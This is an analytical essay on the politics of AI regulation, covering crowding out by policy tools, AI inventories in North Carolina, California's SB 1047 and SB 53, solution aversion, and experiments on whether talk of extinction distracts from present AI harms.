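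In Mexico, a programme of payments for ecosystem services began with environmental aims and later turned towards reducing poverty. A study of it concluded that its supporters had probably crowded out more effective conservation programmes. A programme designed to protect forests may pay the owners of the most valuable trees, who are not necessarily poor.

In the United States, road engineers, carmakers and others supported a fuel tax whose revenue would pay for roads, and their network helped keep the tax in place even as it became less effective. A similar network in Australia had less success. The comparison is better evidence than a single case because it suggests what can happen when a tool's supporters are weaker. But fuel tax also caused more political conflict in Australia, which could explain both the weaker network and the different policy.

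The 17 studies cannot show how common crowding out is. Piross looked for articles that applied the idea of an instrument constituency, and researchers are more likely to apply it where they expect to find one. He also excluded a study of administrative reform in Italy that found no such constituency, because it gave too little detail about the relevant claims.

The inventory may be the clearest candidate for an oversupplied tool in AI policy. Gaikwad and colleagues studied North Carolina, where the governor's office could order agencies to list their AI systems without waiting for the legislature. But a right to challenge an AI-assisted decision would need new legal authority and staff to hear complaints. Agencies must now notify people who may be affected by AI, but nobody can enforce that duty in court. Oklahoma and Texas have also proposed inventories.

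An official might conclude from a published inventory that the state has dealt with the problem. Gaikwad and colleagues call this risk "legitimacy before protection" and say they haven't shown that it happens, but they suggest a way to check. North Carolina plans to set up a public feedback channel by December 2026 and to disclose the use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027. If officials cite the inventory as a reason to delay such steps, the worry will look more justified.

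Regular reviews could reduce the danger. One of the studies Piross discusses suggests that evaluations should cover alternative tools as well as the one in use. For an inventory, that would mean asking whether to spend the next dollar on improving the list or on paying someone to answer complaints.

### What several problems can add

A bill that addresses several problems can win a majority even if a bill addressing any one of them would not. Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty would support the bill because they fear an AI catastrophe, and 25 because they want to protect employees who report wrongdoing. If four members belong to both groups, the bill has 51 votes. It would fail if even one member of the first group withdrew support because of the employee protections.

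The thalidomide disaster probably won extra votes for the American drug law of 1962, but the law's requirement to prove effectiveness didn't match the scare, which was about safety.

California's two attempts to regulate frontier AI seem at first to be a more recent example. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53.

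| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan, take reasonable care, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
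| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the attorney general, including for damages after a critical harm | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |

The stated problem changed little. Both bills were mainly about catastrophes, including biological weapons and large cyberattacks, although SB 53 more explicitly mentions models that evade their developers' control. SB 53's supporters also put more weight on transparency. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report favoured disclosure and whistleblower protection. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues.

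The remedy changed much more. SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Wiener therefore kept his problem and gave up much of his remedy, the reverse of what Kingdon's transit supporters did. By the test of persistence, this is evidence against problem shopping.

SB 53 is weak evidence that a bill wins a majority by addressing more problems. SB 1047 also included whistleblower protection and a plan for public computing, and it passed both houses before the governor vetoed it. SB 53 was a lighter law, which made it easier for him to sign. By then the models had also changed, and an attempt in Congress to ban state AI laws had failed.

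Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and because it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed. He may reasonably have thought they mattered less for a law that requires companies to publish information than for one that exposed them to expensive lawsuits. If so, he probably objected to the severity of SB 1047's remedy more than he indicated in his veto message.

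### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay published studies of solution aversion, the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes its remedy.

In one experiment, Americans read a forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Some read about a remedy based on government regulation, and others about a free-market remedy, such as profitable green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation and 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' answers differed little between the two versions.

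Solution aversion was not confined to conservatives. In an experiment about violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The difference of 33 percentage points is striking because the Republicans had read the same forecast. It may exaggerate how much their beliefs changed, since saying "I doubt it" is also a way to object to regulation. The result also concerns climate policy, on which Americans had argued along party lines for years, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI, on which many people have less settled views.

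Researchers could easily run a similar experiment on AI. They could give all participants the same warning about dangerous models, then tell half that the remedy is a compulsory licence and the other half that it is a tax credit for safety research. If the group told about the licence believed less in the danger, advocates would have a reason to propose lighter remedies first. They would also have a reason to hide their real remedy until people had accepted the problem, even though they should disclose it.

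### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics often worry that campaigns about extinction distract from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, addressing both kinds of harm in one campaign could weaken support for reducing the present ones.

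Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, except for one group that saw none. One group read about AI's threats to human existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

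The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were higher than those of people who saw no headlines by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people consistently less worried about present harms:

- Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The third found a smaller rise of 0.12, which could easily have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests.
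- Ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second experiment. This is the result most favourable to the critics, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the same correction. In the third experiment, with more participants, the ratings rose by 0.11, which was also compatible with no effect.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average. They announced the distraction test before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked a convenient result afterwards.

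The experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop worrying about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about governments. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence has no time left for faulty benefits software. Research money and newspaper space are limited in the same way. Researchers would have to follow hearings, budgets or news coverage over time to test whether this distraction happens.

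People in all four groups, the three that saw headlines and the one that saw none, thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition, because supporters who fear extinction can probably say so without convincing the others that bias is unimportant.

### Checking whom a story names

Advocates could examine their stated problem before they write a remedy. The framework that Gaikwad and colleagues published in 2026 includes an "agent test" for this purpose, which builds on Stone's work on causal stories. A reader looks at how a document describes a harm and asks whether it identifies:

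- an institution responsible for the harm
- somebody who caused it on purpose
- a person or company that the rule would regulate
- the people affected

Gaikwad and colleagues applied the framework to 49 AI policy documents from 19 American states, 31 of them from North Carolina. They also interviewed nine members of the council that advised North Carolina on its AI plan, five before the plan came out in July 2026 and four afterwards. Language models helped sort the documents, but people checked the results and decided which provisions were legally binding.

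Of the harms traced in North Carolina, only sexual imagery already had an AI-specific penalty in force. The law makes it a crime to create or share AI-generated sexual images of identifiable children, and people shown in altered private images can sue. These cases involve an offender who acted on purpose and an identifiable victim.

The state's plan describes the risk of AI in benefits decisions very differently. It warns that AI could "compromise the integrity" of eligibility decisions, but names no victim or wrongdoer. As a safeguard, it proposes that a human make the final decision. A mother whose application is rejected because of a software error can still appeal through the ordinary process, but the AI rules give her no right to learn that software was involved.

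Gaikwad and colleagues treat the connection between the story and the remedy as a pattern, without concluding that the story determined the remedy. The agency responsible for a benefits decision is easy to identify even though the plan does not blame it. Another North Carolina bill would regulate AI developers without accusing them of harmful intent, so a law does not have to portray the people it regulates as villains. Legislators also find it unusually easy to agree about sexual images of children.

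Gaikwad and colleagues had no record of who had campaigned for the sexual imagery law, so they could not tell whether advocates started with the victims and looked for a remedy, or already wanted a criminal offence and described the harm to suit it. Dated drafts and letters from supporters would be the best place to look.
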